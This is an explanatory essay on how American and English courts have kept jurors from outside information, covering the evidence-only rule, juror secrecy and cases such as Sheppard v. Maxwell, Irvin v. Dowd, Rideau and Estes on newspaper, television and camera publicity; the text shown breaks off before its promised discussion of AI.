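# How courts adapted to newspapers, television and search engines, and what that implies for AI

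## Why jurors must not learn about a case outside court

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, a jury of ordinary citizens, usually twelve, decides whether a person accused of a serious crime is guilty. The judge rules on the law and on what the jurors may hear, and the jurors must decide the facts using only the evidence given in court. Newspapers, radio, television and search engines each gave jurors a new way to learn about a case outside court. Since late 2022, generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which write an answer to a question instead of listing sources, have given them another. Courts and legislatures have had to decide how to respond each time.

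"Outside information" is anything about a case that reaches a juror other than through the evidence and the judge's instructions. It may come from a headline, a neighbour's opinion, a visit to the scene of the crime or a search result.

### The evidence-only rule

The rule that jurors must not learn about a case outside court is newer than the jury itself. Jacob Kistler's *Twitter Taint*, a law-review article on publicity and jury selection, traces the jury to medieval England, where twelve men of the neighbourhood accused the defendant on oath. They were supposed to know the accused's character but often relied on rumour. Later, an accused person could ask for a separate twelve, chosen by the justices.

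Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Patterson v. Colorado* (1907), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic American statement of the modern rule that jurors must reach their conclusions "only by evidence and argument in open court", whatever they hear in private talk or read in print. A newspaper that tells jurors a witness is a perjurer obstructs justice even if the witness did lie, Holmes wrote, because jurors must not reach even a correct conclusion that way. English jurors swear to give "a true verdict according to the evidence". Under the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, they commit a crime if they intentionally do something from which others could reasonably conclude that they mean to try the case on any other basis.

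Jurors may know something about a case before the trial. In *Patton v. Yount* (1984), Kistler notes, all but two of 163 prospective jurors had heard of the case, and the U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the conviction because the test is whether jurors hold opinions too fixed to set aside. Jurors may also draw on their general experience. *Warger v. Shauers* (2014) concerned a road accident in which a motorcyclist lost a leg. The jury's foreperson had told the others about a fatal crash that her own daughter had caused, and had remarked that a lawsuit would have ruined the daughter's life. The Supreme Court treated this as "internal" to the jury, part of the general experience that jurors bring with them. Publicity, and information specifically about the case on trial, are "external". Dictionaries and street maps don't fit neatly into either category, and courts tend to forbid them outright.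 Queensland Courts, for example, tells jurors in a handout not to consult "a newspaper, reference book or the internet".

Jurors must not research a case themselves, even though they might find something true and useful, partly because the parties can answer only what they know about. In *Karakaya* (2005), the English Court of Appeal set out two linked principles: the defendant and the public are entitled to know what material the jury considered, and both sides are entitled to a fair chance to address it. *Contempt of Court*, a 2012 consultation paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, quotes the decision at length. In a 2011 English appeal, a juror had looked up the law on joint criminal enterprise, found a wholly incorrect account of it and passed it on to the others, with no lawyer in the room to correct it. Juries also give no reasons for their verdicts,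 so the evidence and the judge's summing-up are the only public record of what a verdict rests on.

Judges also keep some true facts from jurors on purpose. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the defendant was charged with possessing a gun after a previous serious conviction. Old Chief offered to admit that he had such a conviction so that jurors would not learn it was for an assault causing serious injury. The prosecutor refused, the trial judge admitted the record of the conviction, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was an error. The majority accepted that the old assault was relevant, but it relied on Justice Robert Jackson's 1948 explanation that courts exclude a defendant's past crimes because they "weigh too much with the jury". Jurors may convict for the earlier crime, or may be unsure of guilt and convict anyway because they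 think a bad person deserves punishment. The law accepts some loss of information to avoid that. The Law Commission conceded that jurors who suspect information is being kept from them may therefore be right, and it found anecdotal evidence that many who do research are trying to be good jurors. But a quick search on a defendant's name can reveal facts that a judge excluded after hearing argument from both sides.

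The remaining reason is that jurors must decide the case together. Guidance for English judges describes a verdict as the product of the jurors' "common experience of the evidence" and their discussion of it. A juror who has read something the other eleven have not must either keep quiet, so that the twelve no longer decide on the same information, or share it and become a witness whom nobody can cross-examine.

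### The remedies

Courts and legislatures have nine main ways of keeping outside information from jurors or dealing with it once it arrives.

- Voir dire: the questioning of prospective jurors to find and remove those who are biased.
- Postponement: a delay until public attention has faded.
- Moving the trial: a hearing in another place, where fewer people have followed the case.
- Jury instructions, called directions in England: what the judge tells jurors about the law and their conduct, including any ban on research.
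- Sequestration: keeping jurors together under guard, usually in a hotel, away from news and other people.
- Mistrial: the ending of a trial without a verdict, usually followed by a new trial.
- Punishing jurors: a fine or prison, either for contempt of court (conduct that interferes with justice or disobeys a court) or under a specific criminal offence.
- Punishing publishers: contempt proceedings over prejudicial material about a pending case.
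- Takedown orders: court orders to remove or block existing online material until a trial is over.

None of these protects completely. Voir dire depends on people reporting honestly on their own minds, and Kistler observes that judges often have little else to go on. It failed badly in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). After heavy coverage of a murder case in Indiana, the judge moved the trial, but only to the next county, where people had read much the same news. Of 430 people called, the court excused 268 because they had already made up their minds, and eight of the twelve jurors thought the defendant guilty, though they said they could be impartial. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Postponement works when people forget the headlines, but much less well when an online search brings up an old article as easily as a new one. Sequestration protects jurors only once they have taken the oath.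 After a mistrial, witnesses, including victims, may have to testify again.

### Controlling jurors and controlling publishers

American courts focus mostly on the jury because the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and a free press, leaves them little power over publishers. They used to have more. *Patterson*, for example, let stand a fine on a newspaper publisher for articles and a cartoon about a state court. According to *Contempt by Publication* (1962), an article in the *Missouri Law Review*, courts before 1941 generally overruled any defence based on press freedom, if they noticed it at all.

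In *Bridges v. California* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn fines on the *Los Angeles Times* and the union leader Harry Bridges for comments on pending cases. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that courts may punish such comment only when it threatens harm that is "extremely serious" and extremely imminent. Black argued that a looser test would silence people just when the public most wanted to discuss a subject, and that the silence could last for years while a case was pending. Justice Felix Frankfurter, in dissent, thought the decision took from the states a means of securing justice that they had held since the country's founding.

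*Bridges* was about pressure on judges. The U.S. Supreme Court directly addressed the conflict between press and jury in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). After the murder of six members of a family in Sutherland, a Nebraska town of about 850 people, the state courts barred the press from reporting the suspect's confession until a jury had been chosen. The Supreme Court struck the order down. It weighed how much coverage there would be, whether other measures would deal with it, and whether a ban would work. The trial judge had made no finding that other measures would fail, and in such a small town rumour would have spread anyway, perhaps less accurately than the news. The Court declined to rule out such orders in every case, though three justices would have. It also mentioned with approval a milder step, limiting what lawyers, police and witnesses may say.

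English courts instruct jurors too, but they also punish publishers. Under the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a publisher can be guilty of contempt for publishing prejudicial material while proceedings are active, even without meaning to affect the trial. The Law Commission's *Contempt of Court (1)* (2013) treated jurors who search and websites that supply the material as parts of the same problem. It based the law on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial before an impartial tribunal. The tribunal must also appear impartial, and the risk that jurors will see prejudicial coverage can make a court look biased even if they never see it.

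The American approach depends on jurors obeying the judge, while the English one relies on courts having power over publishers. The limits of that power were a problem before the web. In 1976 the US Supreme Court doubted that a Nebraska judge could control newspapers and broadcasters in other states whose reports reached local jurors. In 2012 the Law Commission had the same worry about websites run from abroad.

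### Why breaches stay hidden

Courts can declare a mistrial or punish a juror for outside research only if somebody finds out about it. Before the internet, a juror had to travel to a crime scene to inspect it, and might be seen there, or visit a newspaper archive to find old press reports about a defendant. Now a juror can do both online in seconds without anyone noticing. Courts therefore rely mainly on other jurors to report such research, but they are not dependable. In a survey of English jurors by the jury researcher Cheryl Thomas, published in 2010, 48% said they would not know what to do, or were unsure, if something improper happened during deliberations.

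Jury deliberations are also secret, and the law discourages anyone from reopening them after the verdict. In American federal courts, when someone challenges a verdict, Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) bars the judge from hearing evidence about anything jurors said or did while deliberating. The written exceptions are outside information that improperly reached the jury, outside influence on a juror, and a mistake in filling in the verdict form. In *Warger*, the Supreme Court traced the rule to 1785, when Lord Mansfield, an English judge, refused to read a sworn statement from two jurors that their jury had decided a case by a game of chance.

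The reasons for such a strict rule are that verdicts must be final, that jurors should be able to argue freely, and that losing parties would otherwise harass jurors or tamper with them. But the rule can also shield misconduct by jurors. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to let a convicted defendant use jurors' evidence that several of them had been intoxicated during the trial. In 2017 the Court added an exception of its own for extreme racial bias. A committee comment on Minnesota's version, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, calls the rule a "reasoned compromise" between total immunity for verdicts and some check on jurors' conduct.

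An American juror may testify that another juror brought a search result into the jury room. The judge still may not ask whether it changed anyone's vote, and has to estimate the harm without that information. Under *Remmer v. United States* (1954), courts presume that a private communication with a juror about the case was harmful, but they don't apply this presumption to every contact. The National Association of Attorneys General describes a 2025 case, *United States v. Briscoe*, in which a federal appeals court declined to apply it to a technician who had gone into the jury room to show jurors how to play a video, since the trial judge had announced the visit in open court. The exception that lets jurors testify about outside information doesn't help when a juror searches at home and tells nobody.

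English law makes it a crime for anyone to intentionally disclose what jurors said or how they voted in deliberations, or to try to find out. The offence, under section 20D of the Juries Act 1974, carries up to two years in prison, subject to listed exceptions. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that it continues to apply after the trial ends, unlike the other juror offences introduced with it. English appeal courts will not hear evidence of deliberations unless it concerns outside influence or, perhaps, a jury that refused to deliberate at all and tossed a coin. In *Mirza* (2004) the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that protecting the jury might leave some miscarriages of justice uncorrected. Critics strongly attacked that reasoning. In practice, an English juror with concerns needs to raise them before the verdict.

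Secrecy also hampers researchers, who mostly have to rely on what jurors admit. A New Zealand study of 49 trials in 1998, before most people used the internet, found that jurors in five of them had made their own inquiries into the facts, for example by visiting the scene. A study of 41 trials in New South Wales from 1997 to 2000 found that 3% of jurors had deliberately looked for media coverage. The two studies counted different things, and neither could count jurors who kept quiet.

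### Four dates

Four dates make it possible to compare technologies: when each became common, when someone first documented harm from it in a jury trial, when a court or legislature first made a general rule in response, and when someone first tested whether that rule worked. A general rule, such as a statute or a model instruction, covers all trials of a certain kind rather than a single case. A test provides evidence about what jurors actually do or decide, for example through a survey or an experiment with mock juries (people who play jurors so that researchers can vary what they have seen). Some rules have never been tested in this way.

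The response lag is the time from the first documented harm to the first general rule written for it. Many breaches stay hidden, so the harm probably began before it was documented, and the lag is best read as a minimum. Whether a lag is slow depends partly on when the technology became common. Five years is slow if most homes had the device long before, but less so if it was still spreading.

The length of the lag depends just as much on which rule one counts as the response. The earliest appeal in the Law Commission's list of recent English cases, most of them about jurors and the internet, dates from 2005. According to the Law Commission's *Contempt of court* project page, the Commission recommended a criminal offence of juror research in December 2013 and Parliament created one in 2015, a lag of ten years. But the handbook for English judges already contained a model direction against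 searching the internet in 2010, and counting that direction instead gives a lag of five years at most.

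## The Sheppard murder trial and the newspapers

American jurors were reading about cases in newspapers long before any court set out in detail how a trial judge should respond. When the former vice-president Aaron Burr stood trial for treason in Virginia in 1807, most people in the area had already formed opinions, partly from the papers. The Supreme Court recalled in 1976 that Chief Justice John Marshall had to question two panels of prospective jurors closely. The Court gave its fullest account of a trial judge's duties in such cases in 1966, when it ruled on the case of Sam Sheppard, an Ohio doctor.

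### The murder and the press campaign

On 4 July 1954 someone beat Marilyn Sheppard, who was pregnant, to death in the bedroom of her lakeside home in Bay Village, a suburb of Cleveland. Her husband, Sam Sheppard, said that he had dozed off downstairs, woken to her cry and struggled in the dim light with a "form" that knocked him unconscious. He said he then chased a form to the lake shore and passed out again. According to Justice Tom Clark's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), officials suspected him from the start. The coroner reportedly told his men that morning, "let's go get the confession out of him".

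Police and the coroner told reporters that Sheppard had refused a lie detector test, and the refusal became front-page news. On 20 July a front-page editorial charged that somebody was "getting away with murder". The next day's was headed "Why No Inquest? Do It Now, Dr. Gerber", and Gerber, the coroner, called an inquest the same day. He held it in a school gymnasium, with live microphones and several hundred spectators. Sheppard answered questions for five and a half hours, some of them about a love affair. His lawyers could attend but not take part. When his chief counsel tried to put documents on the record, the coroner threw him out of the room and women in the audience cheered. On 30 July a front-page editorial was headed "Why Isn't Sam Sheppard in Jail?", and police arrested him at ten that night. Clark did not say that the editorials caused the inquest or the arrest.

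Some of what the papers printed never became evidence. During the inquest a detective announced that scientific tests had proved the killer washed away a trail of blood, which cast doubt on Sheppard's story, but no witness testified to this at the trial. The papers named several women as Sheppard's lovers, while the testimony showed only one affair. Sheppard also gave interviews and wrote articles protesting his innocence. By the time of the verdict, clippings from the three Cleveland newspapers filled five volumes.

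### What reached the jurors

Twenty-five days before the trial date, the court called 75 prospective jurors, and all three newspapers printed their names and addresses. All of them then received letters or telephone calls about the case, some anonymous and some from friends. The trial opened on 18 October, two weeks before an election in which the trial judge, Edward Blythin, was defending his seat and the chief prosecutor was running for another judgeship. Sheppard's lawyers asked Blythin to postpone the trial and move it elsewhere. He delayed his decision until he saw whether he could find a jury. All but one of the jurors he seated had read or heard about the case, but they all said it would not influence them, and he refused both requests.

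The courtroom measured 26 feet by 48. Blythin had a table for about twenty reporters put inside the bar, the area normally kept for lawyers and court staff. One end of the table was less than three feet from the jury box. Reporters also had three of the four rows of public seats, and a radio station broadcast from the room next to the one where the jury rested and deliberated. With so many reporters moving about, Sheppard often had to leave the courtroom to speak privately to his lawyers. To raise a point out of the jury's hearing, lawyers had to go to the judge's chambers, and reporters packed the anteroom and competed to find out what had been said. What they learned often appeared in newspapers that the jurors could buy.

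The jurors went home every night. Judge Blythin told them, "I would suggest to you and caution you" not to read or listen to anything about the case, and promised that they would "feel very much better" for it. He repeated this advice from time to time. At least seven of the twelve had a Cleveland newspaper delivered at home, and nobody asked the other five whether they did. The jurors' pictures appeared in the Cleveland papers more than forty times during the trial.

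Judge Blythin was reluctant to find out what the jurors had heard. In November a radio commentator, Robert Considine, likened Sheppard to a perjurer, and the defence asked the judge to find out how many jurors had heard the broadcast. He refused, saying, "We are not going to harass the jury every morning". A few days later an eight-column headline reported that Marilyn had called her husband a "Jekyll-Hyde". No witness ever testified to this. The defence asked for a mistrial, and Blythin refused that request too.

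In the seventh week Walter Winchell, a nationally known broadcaster, reported on Cleveland television and radio that a woman under arrest for robbery in New York claimed to have been Sheppard's mistress and to have had his child. This time Blythin asked the jurors whether they had heard the report, and two said they had. He asked each of them one question: "Would that have any effect upon your judgment?" Both said no. He accepted their answers, told the jury to pay no attention to "that type of scavenging", and refused a mistrial. It was the only time during the trial that anyone checked what the jurors had heard, and one in six admitted hearing something highly damaging. The true number may have been higher, since jurors had to admit it in open court.

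Blythin sequestered the jury only for its deliberations, which lasted five days and four nights. Even then the jurors could telephone home every day. Bailiffs, the court officers guarding them at the hotel, had removed the telephones from the jurors' rooms but let the jurors use the ones in the bailiffs' rooms. The jurors placed the calls themselves, the bailiffs could hear only one side of each conversation, and nobody kept a record of who called whom. Blythin had never told the bailiffs to prevent the calls. When the defence found out after the verdict and asked for a new trial, the court refused without taking evidence.

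### The ruling and the retrial

The jury convicted Sheppard of second-degree murder on 21 December 1954, and he received a life sentence. The Ohio courts upheld the verdict, and in 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Sheppard petitioned a federal court in 1963, and in July 1964 a district judge declared the conviction void and released him on bail.

The federal appeals court covering Ohio disagreed, by a divided vote. In the Sixth Circuit's *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1965), Judge O'Sullivan called some of the Cleveland coverage "shameful journalism" but said that a prisoner had to prove his trial was unfair and could not ask judges to assume it. The questioning of prospective jurors ran to nearly 1,600 pages. Only 14 of the 75 had been excused for firm opinions about guilt, and the defence had not used all its challenges. Everyone on the final jury had sworn to be impartial.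 O'Sullivan argued that to free Sheppard, judges would have to conclude from the publicity alone that the jurors had broken their oaths. No one had shown that the telephone calls included anything improper, either.

On 6 June 1966 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. Justice Hugo Black dissented without giving reasons. Clark's majority opinion held that Sheppard did not have to show that the coverage had changed any juror's mind, because the circumstances taken together made prejudice probable. The Court had used the same reasoning a year earlier in *Estes v. Texas*, a case about a televised trial. Clark also cited a 1959 case in which the Court had overturned a conviction even though every juror denied being influenced by news articles.

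The Court based its ruling on how Blythin ran the trial. Clark said he could not hold that the publicity beforehand was enough, by itself, to make the trial unfair. Blythin had repeatedly said that he could not restrict the press. Clark thought this belief made the judge's failure to control the trial worse, because Blythin saw the newspapers as the problem and never considered the things he did control.

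Justice Clark listed the steps Judge Blythin could have taken to protect the trial. Blythin should have limited the number of reporters, kept them outside the bar and regulated their conduct. He should have shielded the witnesses, who were barred from hearing one another in court but could read the full testimony in the paper. He could have forbidden lawyers, witnesses, parties and court officials to talk to the press about matters such as Sheppard's refusal to take a lie detector test, his statements to officials or what a witness would probably say. He could have asked the city and county to restrain their own employees, and warned reporters against publishing material that was not in evidence. A short postponement would have taken the trial past the election. Where news before a trial threatened its fairness, judges should delay the case or send it to another county. Blythin should also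 have raised the question of sequestering the jury without waiting for the lawyers to ask. Clark called overturning a conviction afterwards a palliative, and told courts to prevent the harm by "rule and regulation".

The ruling came almost twelve years after the murder, and Sheppard had spent nearly ten of those years in prison. Ohio tried him again, and the second jury acquitted him. The acquittal is consistent with the view that the coverage had tainted the first verdict but can't prove that, because witnesses and evidence change in twelve years and the two juries did not hear the same trial.

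The Supreme Court took twelve years after Sheppard's trial to tell every trial judge what to do about publicity, and the American Bar Association took fourteen to approve its standards on fair trials and the press, in 1968. The lag is about thirty years if counted from the trial of Bruno Hauptmann, where lawyers, judges and editors had seen much the same thing. Hauptmann was tried in a small New Jersey community in the 1930s for the kidnapping and murder of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son. Criticism of the "carnival" atmosphere there led to voluntary guidelines for the press and the bar, but these did little to protect Sheppard in Cleveland. The Court's ruling relied on inference about how publicity affects jurors, and most experiments on the question came later.

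### Irvin v. Dowd

Five years before the Sheppard ruling, in *Irvin v. Dowd*, the Court threw out a conviction because of publicity before the trial. The figures on the jury pool were far worse than in Sheppard's case. Police arrested Leslie Irvin in April 1955 after six murders around Evansville, Indiana, and the prosecutor and police announced in press releases that he had confessed to all six. Newspapers carrying these stories went to about 95% of homes in the county where he was tried. A reporter stopped people on the street to ask whether Irvin was guilty and how he should be punished, and local stations broadcast the answers.

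In Irvin's case, the judge excused 268 people for fixed opinions, about 62% of those called. In Sheppard's case, 14 of 75 were excused for that reason, or 19%, though the jury was filled before the court had gone through all 75. The Supreme Court found that 370 of Irvin's prospective jurors, almost 90% of those asked, had some belief in his guilt, from suspicion to certainty. Eight of them ended up on the jury. One juror said he could not give Irvin the benefit of the doubt, and another said, "You can't forget what you hear and see".

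Clark also wrote this opinion. He accepted that jurors could know something about a notorious case, since otherwise hardly anyone fit to serve would qualify. But he gave little weight to the eight jurors' promises to set their opinions aside. He thought they were sincere, but that people asked in front of others whether they can be fair tend to say yes. The jurors in Sheppard's case had sworn that they had no opinion at all, so the Court looked mainly at what happened to them afterwards.

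Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result in *Irvin* but wanted to go further. He complained that every year the Court received serious claims that inflammatory newspaper stories, often published with the prosecutor's help, had distorted trials. He wrote that the Court had not yet decided that "the poisoner is constitutionally protected in plying his trade". In *Sheppard* the majority left open what penalties a judge could impose on the press.

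### Why judges cannot simply silence the press

A Nebraska judge restricted the press directly in October 1975, after the murder of the Kellie family in Sutherland. The prosecutor and the lawyer for the suspect, Erwin Simants, both asked for an order limiting what could be reported, and no lawyer for the press was there to object. The trial judge's version of the order barred the press from reporting five subjects, including Simants's confession and the exact terms of the order. The Nebraska Supreme Court cut the list to three: confessions to police, confessions to anyone else except journalists, and other facts "strongly implicative" of the accused. The ban was to end once a jury was chosen, which happened in January 1976.

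Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Supreme Court in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*, accepted that the judge had acted responsibly and was right to expect intense coverage. The Court still struck down his order, in large part because it was a prior restraint, which stops publication in advance. A newspaper fined after publishing can appeal before the penalty takes full effect, but an order not to publish takes effect at once. News that comes out months late has lost much of its value, so a successful appeal can't undo the damage. American courts therefore presume such orders unconstitutional, and whoever wants one has to justify it.

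The Nebraska judge had found only that publicity "could" harm the trial, and Burger regarded that finding as unavoidably speculative. The state courts had made no finding that the measures in *Sheppard* would be inadequate, though they had some grounds for doubt, since state law required a trial within six months and allowed a move only to neighbouring counties, where people had seen much the same coverage. The order's wording on other "implicative" facts was too vague. The confession had come out at a public hearing, so the order stopped newspapers from reporting what anyone in the room could have heard. Burger refused to say that either the free press or the fair trial always comes first. In practice, though, the decision answered Frankfurter, because it left judges who fear the coverage to manage the jurors, lawyers, police and courtroom, and hardly ever lets them restrict what newspapers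 publish.

### Choosing a jury after heavy publicity today

Because courts can rarely restrict the press, they rely heavily on voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors. In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), a prisoner who had escaped from a work detail was accused of murder, and newspapers had reported his criminal record and confession. The trial judge refused to let his lawyers ask prospective jurors what they had read. Eight of the twelve jurors had heard of the case. As Kistler explains, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that the Constitution requires such "content" questions only where leaving them out would make the trial fundamentally unfair.

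The Supreme Court's *Skilling v. United States* (2010) concerned Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, a Houston energy company whose collapse in 2001 hurt many people in the city. Skilling wanted the trial moved. The judge kept it in Houston and sent 400 prospective jurors a 77-question form that Skilling's lawyers had largely written. He then questioned the remaining candidates individually, which took five hours in total. The jury convicted Skilling on 19 counts and acquitted him on nine.

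Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion held that a court may presume prejudice, without looking at the individual jurors, only in an extreme case, such as that of a man whose filmed confession was shown repeatedly on television in a small Louisiana community. Otherwise the defendant has to show that the actual jury was biased. Ginsburg wrote that Skilling's case was not extreme because Houston was the country's fourth-largest city, the coverage contained nothing like a confession, more than four years had passed since the bankruptcy, and the jury had acquitted him on some counts. The acquittals are good evidence that the jurors weighed the charges separately, but weaker evidence that none of them were biased, since even a hostile jury may refuse to convict on a badly supported charge.

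Three justices dissented on this point. According to *Skilling v. United States*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, Justice Sonia Sotomayor saw much greater harm to Houston and more hostility in the media than the majority did. She reluctantly accepted that the city could have produced an impartial jury, but objected that the judge had not questioned people thoroughly enough to know that he had one, and had been too ready to believe their assurances. Justice Samuel Alito, who voted with the majority, thought that the only question was whether the jurors who sat were impartial. On that view, careful questioning can overcome even a presumption of prejudice. The Jury Expert noted that the majority left this point undecided.

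The dispute over content questions returned in the trial of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother Tamerlan in April 2013, killing three people and wounding hundreds. The court called 1,373 prospective jurors, gave them a 100-question form, and questioned 256 of them over three weeks. The form asked which news sources they followed, how much they had seen about the case and whether it had led them to an opinion. The judge struck out a proposed question asking them to list the facts they had learned. He thought it would produce "unmanageable data" and wrongly emphasise knowledge over bias. He did let the defence follow up with several individuals. Tsarnaev's lawyers did not contest his guilt, and the jury recommended death.

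In 2020, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, overturned the defendant's death sentence in *United States v. Tsarnaev*. The court's own 1968 precedent required judges in highly publicized cases to find out "the kind and degree" of each prospective juror's exposure to the publicity if a lawyer asked. Jurors who are asked only whether they have read anything that might influence them must judge their own bias, and the judge can't check their answers without knowing what they read. According to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court wrestles with to speak the truth*, the appeals court found that the trial judge had not met the 1968 requirement for nine of the twelve jurors.

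In *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022), the Supreme Court restored the death sentence by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas held that trial judges have broad discretion over what to ask prospective jurors and are best placed to judge their candour, and that an appeals court cannot take away that discretion by requiring a particular question. He wrote that jury selection in Boston, taken as a whole, had been "eminently reasonable". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that appeals courts have any general power to impose procedures on trial judges. The three dissenters, led by Justice Stephen Breyer, objected instead that the trial judge had kept out evidence that Tamerlan had committed three earlier murders, which might have supported the claim that he led his younger brother into the bombing. Breyer defended the appeals courts' supervisory power but did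 not argue that the judge had to ask the omitted question. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Overturns Appeals Court Decision Reversing Death Sentence* reported that the case then went back to an earlier stage of appeal.

American law therefore relies heavily on the trial judge, who failed Sheppard in 1954. Thomas had a fair point that a judge who watches people answer knows more than an appeals court reading a transcript, and three weeks of questioning in Boston was very different from Blythin's single question. But the appeals court's objection resembles what Clark wrote about promises of fairness in 1961. Kistler proposes a compromise that would give defendants a right to ask individual jurors what they had seen, but only when the coverage is nationwide, so that moving the trial would achieve little, and includes emotional facts that would be blatantly prejudicial if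 a lawyer presented them in court. The Supreme Court has not adopted such a test, and a judge in a case like Tsarnaev's may still decline to ask.

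## Television confessions and cameras in court

American judges can rarely stop newspapers from printing a story, but they can keep cameras out of their courtrooms, and from 1937 nearly all of them did. In the late 1970s, many states began to let cameras back in, while the federal trial courts mostly kept the ban.

### The ban after the Hauptmann trial

According to Newsweek, some 700 writers and broadcasters and 132 camera operators came to the 1935 trial of Bruno Hauptmann for the murder of the Lindbergh baby. The judge allowed filming only before and after each session, but newsreel crews ignored this rule and filmed a heated exchange while the court was sitting, according to the design podcast 99% Invisible. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Cameras in the Courtroom* notes that the New Jersey court rejected Hauptmann's argument on appeal that the cameras had denied him a fair trial.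 Joseph Costa, who photographed the trial for the New York *Daily News* and had an interest in protecting his profession's access to courts, spent decades denying that the newsreel crew had disrupted the trial, according to *Cameras in Court* (2012), a post on a news photographers' blog.

On 30 September 1937 the American Bar Association adopted Canon 35, a rule of judicial ethics against photography and broadcasting in court. The stated reasons were that these practices detracted from the dignity of the proceedings, degraded the court and misled the public about it. The canon did not mention jurors. In 1952 the association extended the ban to television and added the reason that cameras distract witnesses. In 1951 the California Supreme Court had considered a murder trial that was partly televised. It assumed that the cameras were improper but found no sign that they had influenced the verdict.

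In 1958 the association asked a committee for "reliable factual data" from courts that allowed cameras, according to its own history of the canon, which Justice John Marshall Harlan attached to a 1965 U.S. Supreme Court opinion. The committee's 1962 interim report contained only opinions and recollections, in the form of testimony from media representatives, a summary of an informal conference with people from Colorado and Texas, and comments from officers of state bar associations. In February 1963 the association kept the ban and made small changes to its wording.

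Canon 35 had no legal force until a state adopted it. The New York County Lawyers Association says every state judiciary except Colorado's and Texas's did so. Chief Justice Earl Warren was more cautious in 1965, writing that the canon was reportedly in force in 30 states and that hardly any other state positively allowed televised trials. Donald E. Blake's thesis found that the American Bar Association's main argument shifted over the years from distracting equipment to the constitutional rights of the people on trial.

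### A confession on local television

The broadcasts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963) were filmed in a jail, so no rule about courtroom cameras could have prevented them. On the evening of 16 February 1961, a man robbed a bank in Lake Charles, Louisiana, kidnapped three of its employees and killed one of them. Police arrested Wilbert Rideau within hours. The next morning, a film crew recorded him for about twenty minutes as he admitted the crimes in answer to the sheriff's leading questions, flanked by the sheriff and two state troopers. He had no lawyer, and nobody suggested to the Court that he knew what the film was for.

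A Lake Charles station showed the film on three successive days, to estimated audiences of 24,000, 53,000 and 29,000. Calcasieu Parish (parishes are Louisiana's counties) had about 150,000 people. Justice Tom Clark noted in dissent that the station had taken these numbers from a ratings survey done months earlier, and that nobody knew how many people had watched more than once. If the estimates were right, between a third and 70% of the parish saw the film.

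Rideau's lawyers asked the judge to move the trial, and he refused. Three of the jurors had seen the film, and two held deputy sheriff's commissions, which Clark described as honorary. The defence had used up its challenges, and the judge would not remove these jurors. The jury convicted Rideau of murder, and the court sentenced him to death.

Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, overturned the conviction without examining what the jurors had said about their impartiality. To the tens of thousands who watched it, he wrote, the film was Rideau's real trial, "at which he pleaded guilty to murder". A sheriff had presided over it, and no lawyer was there to tell Rideau he could keep silent. Any later trial in the same community would be "but a hollow formality". Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, therefore required a jury drawn from people who had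 not seen the film.

Clark objected that the majority had shown no link between the broadcasts and the verdict almost two months later. Twenty-four witnesses had testified that Rideau could get a fair trial in the parish, and five that he could not. The three jurors who had seen the film had said they could put it aside. The jury also heard Rideau's oral and written confessions as evidence, so the film told them little about his guilt that they didn't also learn in court. This is a good reason to doubt that the film changed the verdict. But Stewart also objected to how the confession reached the public, before Rideau had a lawyer who could contest it.

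### The televised hearing in Estes

Clark and Stewart changed sides two years later in *Estes v. Texas* (1965). The U.S. Supreme Court was reviewing the conviction of Billie Sol Estes, a Texas financier who had persuaded farmers to buy fertilizer tanks that did not exist. Press clippings about him filled 11 volumes before the trial, and the trial court moved the case about 500 miles to Tyler.

On 24 and 25 September 1962, the judge in Tyler heard a defence request to keep cameras out of the trial. At least 12 cameramen were in the courtroom. Cables ran across the floor, three microphones stood on the judge's bench, and others pointed at the jury box. The potential jurors were also in the room, and were sworn in on the second day in front of the cameras. Stations broadcast the hearing live and repeated it in the evening, and it reached about 100,000 viewers. The judge denied the request. He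 had recently watched a Baptist sermon on television, and reasoned that if cameras were acceptable in a church, they would be acceptable in a properly supervised courtroom. But he postponed the trial for almost a month and dismissed the jury panel.

By October the cameras were in a booth at the back of the courtroom, painted to match the walls. The judge allowed live broadcasts only of the prosecution's arguments and the verdict. Estes's lawyers did not want cameras on them during their own closing argument. Jury selection took a week, much of it spent asking people about the September broadcasts. Four of the jurors had seen or heard at least part of them. The trial took about three days and ended in a conviction.

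The Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to four. Clark's opinion listed the ways in which television might distort a trial:

- Jurors would see from the cameras that the case was a sensation, would feel their neighbours watching them, and would think about the broadcast when they should be listening to testimony. Where courts let jurors go home at night, they could watch selected parts of the trial again, with commentary. After a mistrial or an appeal, the next jury might come from people who had watched the first trial.
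- Witnesses might become frightened, or cocky and prone to exaggerate. They could watch earlier witnesses on television and adjust their own stories.
- Judges would have to supervise the broadcasters as well as the trial. In states that elect judges, a televised trial could become "a political weapon".

Clark also thought close-ups of a defendant were a form of harassment. Photographers had tried to take a picture of the page Estes was reading at his lawyers' table.

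Clark conceded that knowledge of these effects was limited, and that "one cannot put his finger on its specific mischief". He thought harm was probable enough that Estes did not have to prove it. Clark had demanded such proof in *Rideau*, but he distinguished that case because publicity outside a courtroom is hard to control, whereas the Texas judge had let the cameras in. Warren, joined by two other justices, argued that a defendant could never prove this kind of harm, because a film of a trial cannot show a juror's mind wandering to the camera.

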